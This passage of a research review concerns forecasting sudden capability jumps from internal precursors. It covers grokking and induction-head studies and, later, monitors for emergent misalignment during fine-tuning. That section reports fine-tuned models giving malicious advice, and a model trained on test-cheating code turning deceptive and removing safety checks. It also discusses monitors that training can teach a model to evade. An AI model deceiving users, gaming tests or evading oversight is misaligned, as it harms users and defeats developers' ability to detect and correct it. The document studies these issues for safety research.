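Howe found the ratio by searching through completed runs, so it needed a test on new ones. In the third blind test, with a learning rate that none of the earlier runs had used, the five jumps came at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step. All were inside the interval, though its width made the test fairly easy to pass. In a familiar configuration, an interval of 1,250 steps is not much narrower than the 1,750-step range in which earlier runs jumped. The ratio is more useful when nobody knows how fast the new configuration will learn.

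The rule also limits how much warning the alarm can give, because about 84% of the wait is already over when it goes off. Nobody knows why the figure is 84%, or whether it would hold for another ability or architecture. Howe suggests, but has not tested, that patterns in the training data compete to influence the weights, so having more to learn delays both the head and the jump.

### One ability in small networks

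The forecasts concern a single ability, induction, in two-layer networks trained on artificial languages. Howe knew to watch the previous-token head because Olsson and colleagues had already described the induction circuit. Researchers would have to find a precursor before they could forecast an ability whose circuit is unknown.

They would also need many runs for calibration. The first interval came from 15 completed runs in which the ability had appeared, and the false-alarm rate came from runs that Howe built to prevent the ability from appearing. The timing of the jump also varied little across the 30 main runs. The latest jump came 1.31 times as late as the earliest, just above the minimum of 1.3 that Howe had set for the experiment to count.

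There appears to be no independent replication yet. Howe recorded the predictions in a public code repository before running the tests, but did not register them with an outside body.

### What failed in the grokking experiments

Howe had developed these rules on 466 grokking runs, including transformers learning modular arithmetic and simpler networks learning to recognise handwritten digits. In some runs, Howe held the overall size of the weights fixed or encouraged a particular kind of representation, which changed the time of the jump by a factor of up to about 100.

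On the digit task, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median lead of 10,400 steps on held-out seeds, or 60% of the wait between memorisation and generalisation. It raised no false alarms in networks that had learned the wrong structure. In a further test on new runs, with predictions fixed in advance, the median lead was 18,000 steps.

The same approach failed when Howe trained the forecaster on ordinary runs and tested it on runs with an intervention. The forecaster had avoided false alarms partly by using the size of the weights, and the interventions broke the link between that size and the jump. A probe that used only the content of the representations still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms when networks without the ability resembled those about to gain it.

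Adding knowledge of the mechanism solved part of this problem. Howe combined the probe with a range of weight sizes in which earlier experiments had shown grokking could occur. This version gave a median lead of 12,400 steps on the runs with interventions and missed no jumps.

Thresholds fitted to modular arithmetic failed on digits, and vice versa. On one set of arithmetic runs, no rule could keep false alarms within the 5% cap. Some networks that never generalised showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before their jumps.

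The label-free probe with the 34,200-step lead failed on new runs because it gave false alarms in networks that had learned the wrong structure. Howe found that the probe had mostly been detecting whether a run included an intervention. Since the interventions also changed the timing of grokking, detecting an intervention could easily look like forecasting the jump.

### Rival forecasts of grokking

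Other researchers have proposed warning signs for grokking, often because a measure changed before accuracy on unseen examples did. Sivasankar (2026) explains in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* why this timing is weak evidence. In all 179 runs that grokked, the network memorised its training examples first, so anything that changes during memorisation also comes before grokking.

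Sivasankar previously presented one such measure, the extent to which a network's neurons share a frequency, as the earliest available predictor of circuit formation, but withdrew that claim in the 2026 revision. Among runs of the same task, the time when the neurons came to share a frequency was only weakly related to the time of grokking (rank correlation 0.18).

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) report false alarms as well as lead time. They track the probabilities a network gives to the right answers on 100 training examples, and fit a simple linear model to how these change over a short window of training. A large error in the fit means the network's behaviour has stopped changing in a regular way. They tested three alarm rules on 17 training runs on modular addition, five of which grokked.

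| Error needed for an alarm | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the run's baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| 10 times, in two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| 20 times, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

The middle rule, chosen in advance, gave a false alarm in half of the runs that did not grok. It gave only four correct alarms, so its median lead is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and caught no grokking runs.

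Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, predict the length of the wait from the size of the weights. Let V be the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay shrinks V by a roughly constant percentage at each step after memorisation, and they propose that the network generalises when V falls to a critical level V*. The wait is then

delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

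where V_mem is the value of V when the network has memorised its training examples, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay setting. The correction κ is needed because V shrinks only about a quarter as fast as weight decay alone would make it.

In the main configuration, V_mem is about 11,900, V* is about 2,500, κ is 0.252, η is 0.001 and λ is 1. The logarithm is 1.56 and the denominator is 0.000504, so the predicted delay is about 3,100 steps. Halving the weight decay would double the predicted delay.

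Truong and colleagues set κ and V* using this one configuration, then predicted the delay in 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays. The average error was 17.7%, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. Runs with identical settings differ by about 20%, so the formula could hardly have done better. On a wider set of 46 runs, including another architecture and other moduli, the average error was 23.3%, and it reached 67% for addition modulo 53.

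This is the most accurate of these rival forecasts, but much of its accuracy may come from the learning rate and weight decay, which the researcher chooses before training. The error covers only networks that grokked, so it doesn't count false alarms. Howe's interventions also let networks generalise with weights held at a size at which ordinary runs never generalised, so a forecast based on a critical weight size would fail for those networks.

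The same group also forecasts grokking from how evenly a network's representations vary across directions, a measure closely related to the variance-based version of RankMe. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* that this measure fell below 0.609 in all ten of their runs, on average 1,020 steps before grokking. It also fell in simpler networks that did not grok, so it can give false alarms.

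They also fitted a curve that converts the measure into a number of remaining steps, which gives forecasts an average of 12,370 steps ahead. They report an average error of 4.1%, but the 95% interval is 6,000 steps either way. At the average lead, the interval runs from about 6,400 to 18,400 remaining steps.

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) measures how far apart a network's weights end up when it takes one training step on each of two batches of examples, first in one order and then in the other. The difference is larger where the loss landscape is more curved. In 12 runs that grokked, it rose past the alarm level 600 to 1,600 steps before the jump.

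The difference also rose to 30 to 50 times its starting level on two tasks where the networks never generalised. The alarm was set to go off once the difference reached both ten times its starting level and a fixed minimum, so these runs would probably have triggered it too. In networks that grokked, the difference eventually rose to more than 500 times its starting level. But Xu notes that the curves overlap early on, so this gap separates the two groups only in hindsight.

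Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, extends the measure to two language-like tasks. One is SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The signal came before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked, and did not appear in the other. Three of these runs differed only in their random seed:

| Alarm step | Grokking step | Lead time |
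|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,800 | 800 |
| 1,500 | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| 1,500 | 16,000 | 14,500 |

Xu reports that lead time grows in a regular way with the time a network takes to grok. Lead time is the grokking time minus the alarm time, so almost any signal that appears at a similar early step in every run would show this relationship. An observer also cannot use this relationship as a forecast, because it requires knowing the grokking time in advance. In the second and third runs, the alarm went off at the same step, but one network grokked 12,000 steps later than the other.

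## Are some capability jumps impossible to see coming?

Some capability jumps might have no earlier signs to measure, although a failed forecast may mean only that researchers chose the wrong measure. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) argue that there are no such signs before language models develop the attention head that copies the preceding token. They base this on the distinction in physics between first-order and second-order phase transitions.

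### Two ways to change state

We can picture a ball in a valley, kept moving by small random knocks. Its position m stands for how much of some structure has formed, and the height of the ground is its energy. A slowly changing condition, r, reshapes the ground.

A simple energy curve for a second-order transition is

E(m) = (r/2)m² + ¼m⁴

While r is positive, there is one valley, at m = 0. As r falls towards zero, the valley flattens, so the ball wanders further and takes longer to return. The variance of its position and its return time both grow roughly as 1/r, so both are about ten times as large at r = 0.1 as at r = 1. Once r is negative, the lowest point moves away from zero, to a distance of √(−r), which is 0.1 at r = −0.01. The structure therefore grows continuously from zero, and the fluctuations increase before it appears.

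Scientists call these warning signs critical slowing down. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) cites studies that look for them before ecological shifts, climate tipping points and epileptic seizures.

A first-order transition needs a curve with more than one valley, such as

E(m) = (r/2)m² − m⁴ + ½m⁶

When r is below about 1.33, this curve has a second valley near m = 1, with a mirror image near m = −1. The valley at m = 0 always has zero energy.

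| r | Energy at the bottom of the second valley | Energy of the ridge between the valleys | Variance in the first valley (r = 1 counts as 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.28 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.1 | −0.53 | 0.0006 | 10 |

The second valley becomes the deepest as r passes 1, but nothing special happens in the first valley. Its walls are still there, and the fluctuations are only a fifth larger than at r = 1.2. An observer who can measure only the first valley therefore cannot tell that a better state now exists. The same is true of the free-energy switch between two solutions.

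If the ball stays in the first valley after r passes 1, its movements may still warn of the jump. The valley flattens as r approaches zero and then disappears, so the ball fluctuates more and more before a late jump. However, a random knock could carry the ball over the ridge earlier.

### A theory of one attention head

Lavie and colleagues studied a network with a single attention head. It received random sequences, usually 25 tokens long with a vocabulary of five, and had to output the previous token at each position. This is the job of a previous-token head, which they call a copy head.

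They derived what a Bayesian learner would conclude from P training sequences. Averaging over the weights gave a probability for each possible attention pattern, and the negative logarithm of that probability serves as the energy. One part of the energy is lower for patterns that need only small weights, and the other is lower for patterns that predict the right tokens. Adding sequences strengthens the second part, so P plays the role of r.

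Physicists describe such a change with order parameters, numbers that distinguish the states before and after it. Here there are two:

attention pattern = c₁ × (equal attention to every token) + c_G × (attention to the preceding token only)

Lavie and colleagues compared two types of attention. Ordinary transformers use softmax, which exponentiates the match scores and rescales them to sum to one. Linear attention, a simplification common in theoretical work, uses the scores directly.

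With softmax, the shares must sum to one, so c_G determines c₁ and only one order parameter is free. The energy has two valleys, one with nearly equal attention and one with strong copying. At about 300 training sequences, the copying valley becomes the deeper one, and the preferred pattern jumps to strong copying in a first-order transition.

Halfway solutions may do badly because a small lead in attention score gains little relative to the penalty on the weights that produce it. If the preceding token's score exceeds each of the other 24 scores by s, softmax gives it eˢ/(eˢ + 24) of the attention. That share is 4% at s = 0, 17% at s = 1.6 and about 50% at s = 3.2. The first 1.6 adds 13 percentage points and the next 1.6 adds 33, while the penalty grows with the square of s from the start.

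Linear attention changes in two steps. The first is a second-order transition, at about 23 sequences by the theory's formula, when the head starts attending equally to every token. Equal attention is useful because it shows which tokens are common in the sequence. With several hundred sequences, copying replaces equal attention quickly but smoothly, a change physicists call a crossover. Growing fluctuations would give warning of the first step, and an observer could follow the second by measuring c_G.

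Lavie and colleagues conclude that with softmax the onset of copying is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities".

### What the experiments check

To test the theory, the researchers trained ten networks at each of 14 dataset sizes, from 1 to 800 sequences. They used Adam, a standard training method, followed by a noisier method that samples from the Bayesian distribution. With softmax, both methods gave a sudden fall in loss and a jump in c_G at about 300 sequences. The theory also predicted that this threshold grows roughly as L(ln L)² for sequences of length L, so going from 25 to 50 tokens nearly triples the data needed.

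The results for linear attention also followed the theory, with some complications. Some Adam runs got stuck at a worse solution, and the researchers excluded these based on the loss alone. In describing the experiments, they put the first transition at about 100 sequences instead of 23, although an appendix shows the attention pattern moving away from zero at about 20. The sampled networks varied most between 300 and 600 sequences, as copying replaced equal attention.

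These experiments are good evidence that softmax produces a jump, but weaker evidence that nothing comes before it. Near the threshold, the researchers trained on 250, 275, 300 and 400 sequences, so they could have missed a change over a narrower range. They compared the loss and the attention patterns but did not look for other internal signs. Their equation also places the first valley slightly above equal attention and moves it a little as P grows, so attention to the preceding token should rise slightly before the jump. But an observer would already need the equation to work out the depth of the other valley from that rise.

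A jump with no internal precursor can still be predictable. Lavie and colleagues predicted the threshold from the sequence length, the vocabulary and the training settings. Similarly, Aoyama and colleagues used batch size and context length to predict when induction heads form. When they repeated six of their configurations with three random seeds each, the timing barely varied between seeds.

### When one part gives warning of another

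Howe trained ordinary softmax transformers, and the previous-token head gave a median of 975 steps' warning of induction. This is compatible with the theory, because Lavie and colleagues ask whether the previous-token head itself can be predicted, while Howe waits for that head to form and then forecasts the rest of the circuit, which is possible even if the head appears without warning.

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) presents a similar forecast as a direct counterexample to Lavie's conclusion. In five Pythia models, induction formed at about 1.241 times the step at which the previous-token head formed. Dong used this fixed ratio to predict when induction would form in six other Pythia models, with a median error of 5%. The ratio was 1.244 in an OLMo model and 1.19 in Howe's small networks.

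Dong's forecast also starts from the previous-token head, so it does not show that anyone can predict when that head will form. The 5% error is also less impressive than it looks, because all the Pythia models Howe examined acquired induction between the same two public checkpoints. Dong therefore had to estimate the dates by interpolation, and a single fixed guess might do nearly as well.

The previous-token head does not always appear to come first. Xu dated several milestones in three models with about a billion active weights and found a different order in each. In OLMo, induction appeared after 23 billion training tokens and the previous-token milestone after 117 billion. However, that milestone required 30 previous-token heads, so the first could have formed much earlier.

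Other experiments support the idea that softmax attention itself can change abruptly. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, a one-layer softmax transformer predicted output bits that each depended on three of 16 input bits. In one closely examined loss drop, two heads shifted from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the correct bits just as the loss fell. Gopalani and Hu saw attention improve gradually before the loss fell, but their main experiments used linear attention, where the theory predicts smoother change. They report similar results with softmax, which are harder to reconcile with a strict rule that softmax attention gives no early sign of a jump.

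### More data is not the same as more training

Like the free-energy formula, the theory is stated in terms of training examples, not training steps, and it assumes that learning has finished. Examples and steps increase together when a network sees new text at every step. But a network may not switch solutions as soon as a better one exists. It may stay in the old loss valley until that valley flattens, which would give warning, or until random variation in the batches pushes it over the ridge.

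All of Lavie's softmax runs reached the better solution, so there was no sign of networks getting stuck. However, the energy curve describes attention patterns, while training changes weights, so the curve does not show the path that training takes. Lavie and colleagues note that this path does not simply run downhill on their curve.

Dong treats the jump as a random event that happens when all the missing parts of a circuit line up at once. In one test, small transformers had to predict the sum of several earlier tokens modulo 64. On easier versions, all runs learned the task at about the same time. On the hardest versions, the time a run took to learn the task varied almost as widely as it would in a memoryless process such as blind search.

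Blind search has no progress measure by Barak and colleagues' definition. A wide spread of waiting times before a jump shows that the number of steps so far is a poor guide to when the jump will come. It does not prove that training is a blind search, because each network's weights could still contain information about the timing of its own jump.

Dong also found that induction needs a minimum share of suitable data. When Dong continued training a Pythia model with 70 million weights on a mixture of plain text and repeated passages, induction never formed in the 12 runs with 26% repeated passages or less. At 28%, it formed in four out of five runs. This minimum is like the point on the energy curve where the second valley first appears. Below it, partial versions of the circuit formed and then dissolved, so an alarm that responds to early structure could go off falsely.

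### General structure before narrow skills

Sometimes the earlier sign is a broader ability. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained a transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties in ten classes. A grammar fixed the order of the parts of speech, and type constraints fixed which words could go together, so a man could walk but a telephone could not. The model learned to write sentences, unscramble them, and build them from given words.

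The model began writing grammatical sentences within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, just as its grammar peaked, it went from almost never to almost always choosing verbs that suited the subject and object. Its ability to unscramble and build sentences rose suddenly soon afterwards. Someone tracking grammar and verb choice from the model's output alone would have had some warning of this rise.

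The model took longer to learn to match descriptions to entities. Its accuracy stayed near 10%, which is chance with ten classes, and later climbed to 30–35%. Lubana and colleagues calculate that, by the time the faster climb began, memorising the pairs seen in training could give at most 20% accuracy, so the model must have been inferring pairs it had not seen.

One explanation for the climb is percolation, the theory of how scattered links join into a large network. An entity and a property are linked if they appear together in the training text. If "man" and "lawyer" both link to "walk", and "man" also links to "stoic", a model can infer that a lawyer can be stoic. With few links, most words are in small, separate groups. Once the number of links passes a threshold, one group starts to include a large part of the class.

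The threshold is roughly

number of links = √(entities × properties)

A class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties has 162,000 possible pairs, but the threshold is only about 400 links. The transition is second-order, because the largest group grows continuously once the number of links passes the threshold. Small groups merge before that point. Since the links are in the training text, someone who knew the classes could in principle follow this process without looking inside the network.

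The model therefore predicts that quadrupling the number of properties will double the training needed before the climb. Lubana and colleagues found this relationship for descriptions. For unscrambling sentences that contain descriptions, the time instead grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5, so quadrupling the properties made it eight times as long. They have no explanation for this difference, and the exponent rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities. The gap between the general ability and the narrow one depends on the language, so an observer would need earlier runs to estimate the lead time.

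### How to show that a jump has no usable precursor

Even if every measure tested fails to predict a jump, an untested one might succeed. A stronger test would be to make many copies of one checkpoint from before the jump and continue training each on the same kind of data in a different random order. If all the copies jump at nearly the same step, the checkpoint already determines the timing, even if nobody knows how to predict it. If they jump at widely different steps, no measurement of that checkpoint can predict the step precisely, though one might still give the probability of a jump by a given step.

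Repeating the test from earlier and later checkpoints would show how much lead time any measure could give. If the scatter stays wide until a few steps before the jump, a precursor may exist but would come too late to use. Researchers would also need runs in which the ability never forms, to count false alarms.

A separate test could identify the kind of transition. Near the threshold, researchers could start some networks with the new structure and others without it, then train both groups on the same amount of data. If each group tends to keep its starting structure, there are probably two valleys. If fluctuations grow and the networks recover more slowly from small disturbances as the threshold approaches, the valley is flattening, and researchers can measure these changes before the jump.

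For induction, the copying test should begin before the previous-token head forms. If that head forms without warning, copies of the network made beforehand should develop it at widely different times. Howe's results suggest that copies made after it forms should acquire induction at much more similar times.

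## Could such a measure warn of a dangerous change in a large model?

Howe forecast induction, a harmless change, in networks small enough to train dozens of them. The nearest evidence on a harmful change in a larger model comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of examples, to write code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with incorrect advice on car maintenance. When a user asked their model for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

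Emergent misalignment changes a model's tendencies rather than its abilities, so it is not strictly a capability jump. It is still a good test case, because researchers can produce it on demand and can learn little about it from the training loss. They measure it by asking the model a set of harmless questions and having a second model grade the answers.

### A sudden turn in the weights

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, studied the effect with as few trained weights as possible. They left the original model unchanged and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adds a correction to the model's calculations. The simplest kind, a rank-1 adapter, can only push a layer's output along a single line, so researchers can follow that one direction through training. According to Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*,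 Turner's group saw a sharp transition to misaligned behaviour, along with a spike in the gradient norm (the overall steepness of the loss) and a sudden turn in the adapter's path.

If vₜ stands for the adapter's weights at step t, the measure of turning is

cos(vₜ₊₅ − vₜ, vₜ₋₅ − vₜ)

The value is −1 if the adapter keeps going straight, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and +1 if it reverses. The formula uses the weights from five steps later, so an observer learns of a turn at least five steps after it happens.

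Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, training it alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At each tested checkpoint, they graded 50 answers to each of eight questions. The adapter turned sharply at about step 200 of the first phase, but the turn did not match the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases, the measure oscillated whether the model was getting better or worse. The gradient norm jumped where the researchers switched datasets and had one other spike, which they call spurious.

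Rao and colleagues seem to have compared the turn in a run with one adapter to misalignment scores from a run with adapters throughout the model, so this is not a clean refutation. But they also found a problem with the behavioural scores. At first, training on about 40 examples of safe advice appeared to correct the model's misalignment and to protect it against a second round of risky advice. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. An internal measure fitted to such scores could track the length of the training answers instead of misalignment.

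### A feature that changes before the test score

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. The autoencoder split the model's hidden states into 2.1 million features, which they ranked by how much more active each became in nine misaligned versions of the model. They then added each of the top 1,000 features to the original model's hidden states to see which produced misaligned answers.

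The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", normally activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Nanda and colleagues require this kind of causal link of a progress measure.

The researchers then varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

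Each mixture produced a separate finished model, so the feature's lead is measured in the share of bad data, not in training steps. The models trained on 5% bad data never failed the test, so the feature's warning about them would have been a false alarm, unless they had a fault that the test missed.

In another experiment, the misalignment test did miss a fault. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated by changing, skipping or hard-coding a program's tests. The model scored 0% for misalignment, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model trained on honest answers. More specific tests showed that the model had become more deceptive. It more often gave confident answers that required tools it did not have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its objective.

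Wang and colleagues found the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned. To see whether they could have found it without that knowledge, they ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning examples. The toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, but someone would have to inspect all 100 and recognise the one that mattered. The researchers acknowledge that this was an easy case, because they knew the behaviour in advance and could bring it out reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief and had one obvious effect.

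### A monitor tested on new datasets

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a real alarm by calibrating it on some datasets and scoring it on others. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion weights each and tracked seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

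For each trait, they gave the original model some instructions that expressed the trait and others that contradicted it. The difference between the average hidden states, scaled to length 1, gave the trait's direction d. At each checkpoint k, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the hidden states into h⁽ᵏ⁾, and calculated

drift along the trait = (h⁽ᵏ⁾ − h⁽⁰⁾) · d

where h⁽⁰⁾ is the average before fine-tuning. A statistical model converted the seven drifts into a predicted share of misaligned answers. The alarm went off if the prediction exceeded 6%, the level at which the researchers counted a checkpoint as dangerous.

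They tested the alarm on 468 checkpoints from 36 new runs. By the behavioural test, 217 of these checkpoints were dangerous.

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| The main direction of drift only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| The overall size of the change in hidden states | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| A single "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
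| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The seven-trait monitor was accurate but gave almost no lead time. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before the behavioural test did in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test, not as advance warning.

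All five of the measure's false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so they were arguably early warnings. The measure raised no alarms in any of the 12 runs that never became dangerous, but one that gave false alarms in 22% of runs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of matching that result. Those 12 runs also all used the same dataset, which barely changed the models' hidden states.

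A harder test used advice on extreme sports. The researchers fine-tuned each model on dangerous answers and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. Training on the safe answers changed the hidden states by up to 72% as much as training on the dangerous ones. Even so, the monitor flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activations on the evaluation questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict its detailed alignment scores afterwards. They do not predict the training step at which behaviour changes.

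A developer who is fine-tuning a model may not need much lead time, because going back to an earlier checkpoint wastes little computing. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models' behaviour every five steps as they were trained for 40 steps to write insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases where it appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance, without any internal measurements. Lead time matters more when going back would waste weeks of computing, or when a model can do harm during training, for example by acting on real computer systems.

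### What a warning system would need

Howe proposes a method that a developer could apply to a large model. For example, the developer might want a warning before the model acquires knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon.

The developer has to name the ability in advance, partly because watching for everything produces too many false alarms. If 100 independent measures each have a 1% chance of a false alarm during a run, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

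The developer also needs a precursor, and there is a candidate for factual knowledge. Zucchet and colleagues (2025), as described by Barez and colleagues, found that attention circuits for recalling facts form during a plateau, before the model's knowledge improves rapidly. But these circuits presumably help with facts of every kind, so they would also form in a model that was never trained on dangerous biology. Howe's trap language caused false alarms for the same reason. The developer would have to look for both these circuits and a sign specific to the subject, such as slightly better answers to related questions.

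Measurements must be frequent enough to catch the change. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all of a model's weights instead of an adapter, the hidden states finished drifting within 10 steps, compared with about 60 for the adapter. Checkpoints saved every thousand steps would miss such a change.

The next requirement is a set of blocked runs, in which the ability cannot form. Something similar already exists for dangerous biology. According to Barez and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 6.9 billion weights on text filtered in different ways, and the filtered models did not learn the targeted material. The purpose was to make models safer, but researchers could also use such models to check that a proposed alarm does not go off when the ability is absent. Howe considers a library of blocked runs the most practical idea to take from the small-network experiments.

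Finally, the developer has to recalibrate the alarm when the training recipe changes. Nghiem and colleagues measured what happens without recalibration.

| What changed | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the dataset | 1.8% |
| All weights trained instead of an adapter | About 22% |
| A larger model, Qwen 14B, without recalibration | 100% |
| Qwen 14B, after recalibration | 16.4% |

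After the switch to training all the weights, the monitor still scored dangerous checkpoints higher than safe ones 92% to 93% of the time, but the alarm threshold was wrong. The alarm also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start, and recalibration did not fix this.

Recalibrating the monitor requires training runs in which the danger appears. The monitor missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers left all the harmful-advice datasets out of calibration, but it missed 68% when they also left out extreme sports, the only remaining dataset that had made all four models dangerous. A developer can easily and deliberately produce runs that show emergent misalignment, but nobody can produce runs that show an ability no model has yet.

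### One run with nothing to compare it to

Howe points out that a developer trains a frontier model once, with no blocked version for comparison. One run without an alarm gives very little evidence about the false-alarm rate. The table shows how many blocked runs must pass without an alarm to establish, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below a given level.

| False-alarm rate to rule out | Silent blocked runs needed |
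|---|---|
| 95% | 1 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Acting on an alarm also makes it harder to learn whether the alarm was right. If the developer stops the run and the ability never appears, stopping may have prevented it, or the alarm may have been false. To find out, the developer would have to keep training a copy of the model under close control, which the alarm was supposed to make unnecessary.

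Branching one large run into several copies would cost less than training each model from scratch. The developer could, for example, remove the dangerous subject from one copy's remaining training data. But the copies share most of their history, so ten copies provide much less information than ten separate runs. A copy may also have learned part of the ability before the branch.

Most comparison runs will therefore have to use small models. Researchers can use these to find a precursor, learn what else makes it form, and test whether a rule such as Howe's ratio holds when the settings change, but they cannot use them to set the threshold for a large model. A monitor calibrated on models of 7 to 9 billion weights worked well on one 14-billion-weight model, Microsoft's Phi-4, but missed every dangerous checkpoint in another, Qwen 14B. A developer could not have predicted which result to expect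 from what was known beforehand.

Small models also cannot provide examples of an ability they never acquire, such as logical deduction in Billa's Pythia models. And a large model's training run may be unusual. Barez and colleagues cite van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who found that abilities usually emerge at similar points across random seeds but some runs differ substantially.

### The case for monitoring internals

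Barez and colleagues argue that capability jumps undermine two common safeguards, because testing a model partway through training gives limited assurance about the finished model, and trends in small models give limited insight into larger ones. Nanda and colleagues raised the same worry, citing the sudden appearance of reward hacking.

Some evidence of useful precursors also comes from outside arithmetic and induction. In models that learn to fill in missing words, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that attention heads began to follow grammatical relations before accuracy on a grammar test improved. When they suppressed this attention pattern, the improvement came later. Barez and colleagues take this result and the fact-recall circuits as evidence that lead time can exist in language models.

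Internal measures might also help when a model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Nghiem and colleagues measured hidden states on neutral prompts partly for this reason, though they have not tried their monitor on models that deliberately hide their behaviour.

Researchers in developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms during training, hope to detect changes that nobody thought to test for. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC through training with this aim, but Barez and colleagues found no demonstration that it can predict a transition before it occurs. Howe makes a similar criticism of Hennick and Corlouer (2026), who derived warning signs for four kinds of transition without reporting lead times or false-alarm rates. Also, any measure computed on a fixed set of examples can reveal only changes that affect those examples.

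### Unknown precursors and spoiled measures

Critics can reply that the abilities of most concern have no known precursor, and Howe agrees. Researchers usually find a precursor by studying a model that already has the ability. In that case, the first model to acquire a dangerous ability would arrive without warning, and the warning system would work only for later models. The system could still be valuable if the first model appears in a controlled setting or is too weak to do much harm with the ability.

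Another objection is that using a measure to shape training may make the measure less useful. Suppose 10 out of 100 training runs produce a dangerous model, and a monitor flags nine of those and nine of the 90 safe ones. If the developer discards every flagged model, 82 remain and one is dangerous, so the dangerous share falls from 10% to 1.2%. But the monitor cannot detect the remaining dangerous model, so running the monitor again will not help.

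The effect is stronger if the model is trained to lower the measure. Gradient descent will then favor any change in the weights that reduces it, including changes that keep the dangerous tendency but stop the monitor from detecting it. A developer can limit this risk by keeping at least one measure out of training and using it only for checks.

Developers already face the temptation to use one measure both to monitor training and to steer it. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, directions in a model's hidden states that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or malice. Chen and colleagues (2025) used movement along these vectors to monitor personality changes during fine-tuning. They also steered the model along a vector during fine-tuning to stop it acquiring the trait. A developer who does both needs some other evidence that the trait is absent, because a low reading might only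 reflect the steering.

### Forecasting from smaller models

Snell and colleagues (2024), whose work Barez and colleagues summarise, forecast abilities without internal measures by fine-tuning smaller models on the task in question. Fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than usual. The researchers measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data and used the results to fit an "emergence law". Using only small models, they could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

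For example, suppose an ability appears in models trained with 25 units of compute after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, and in models trained with 50 units after fine-tuning on 1,000. A developer whose largest model used 50 units has never seen the ability without fine-tuning, but can use the trend towards fewer examples to estimate how much compute a model would need to have the ability without fine-tuning.

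Howe forecasts the training step, whereas this method forecasts how much compute an ability needs. It requires no knowledge of the circuit, and it gives a warning before the large run begins, when cancelling costs least. However, the developer still has to name the ability and collect examples of it. The method also forecasts only up to four times the compute of the largest existing model, so a developer planning a tenfold increase first has to train an intermediate model with at least a quarter of the planned compute.

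Barez and colleagues describe three other kinds of forecast that bear on safety:

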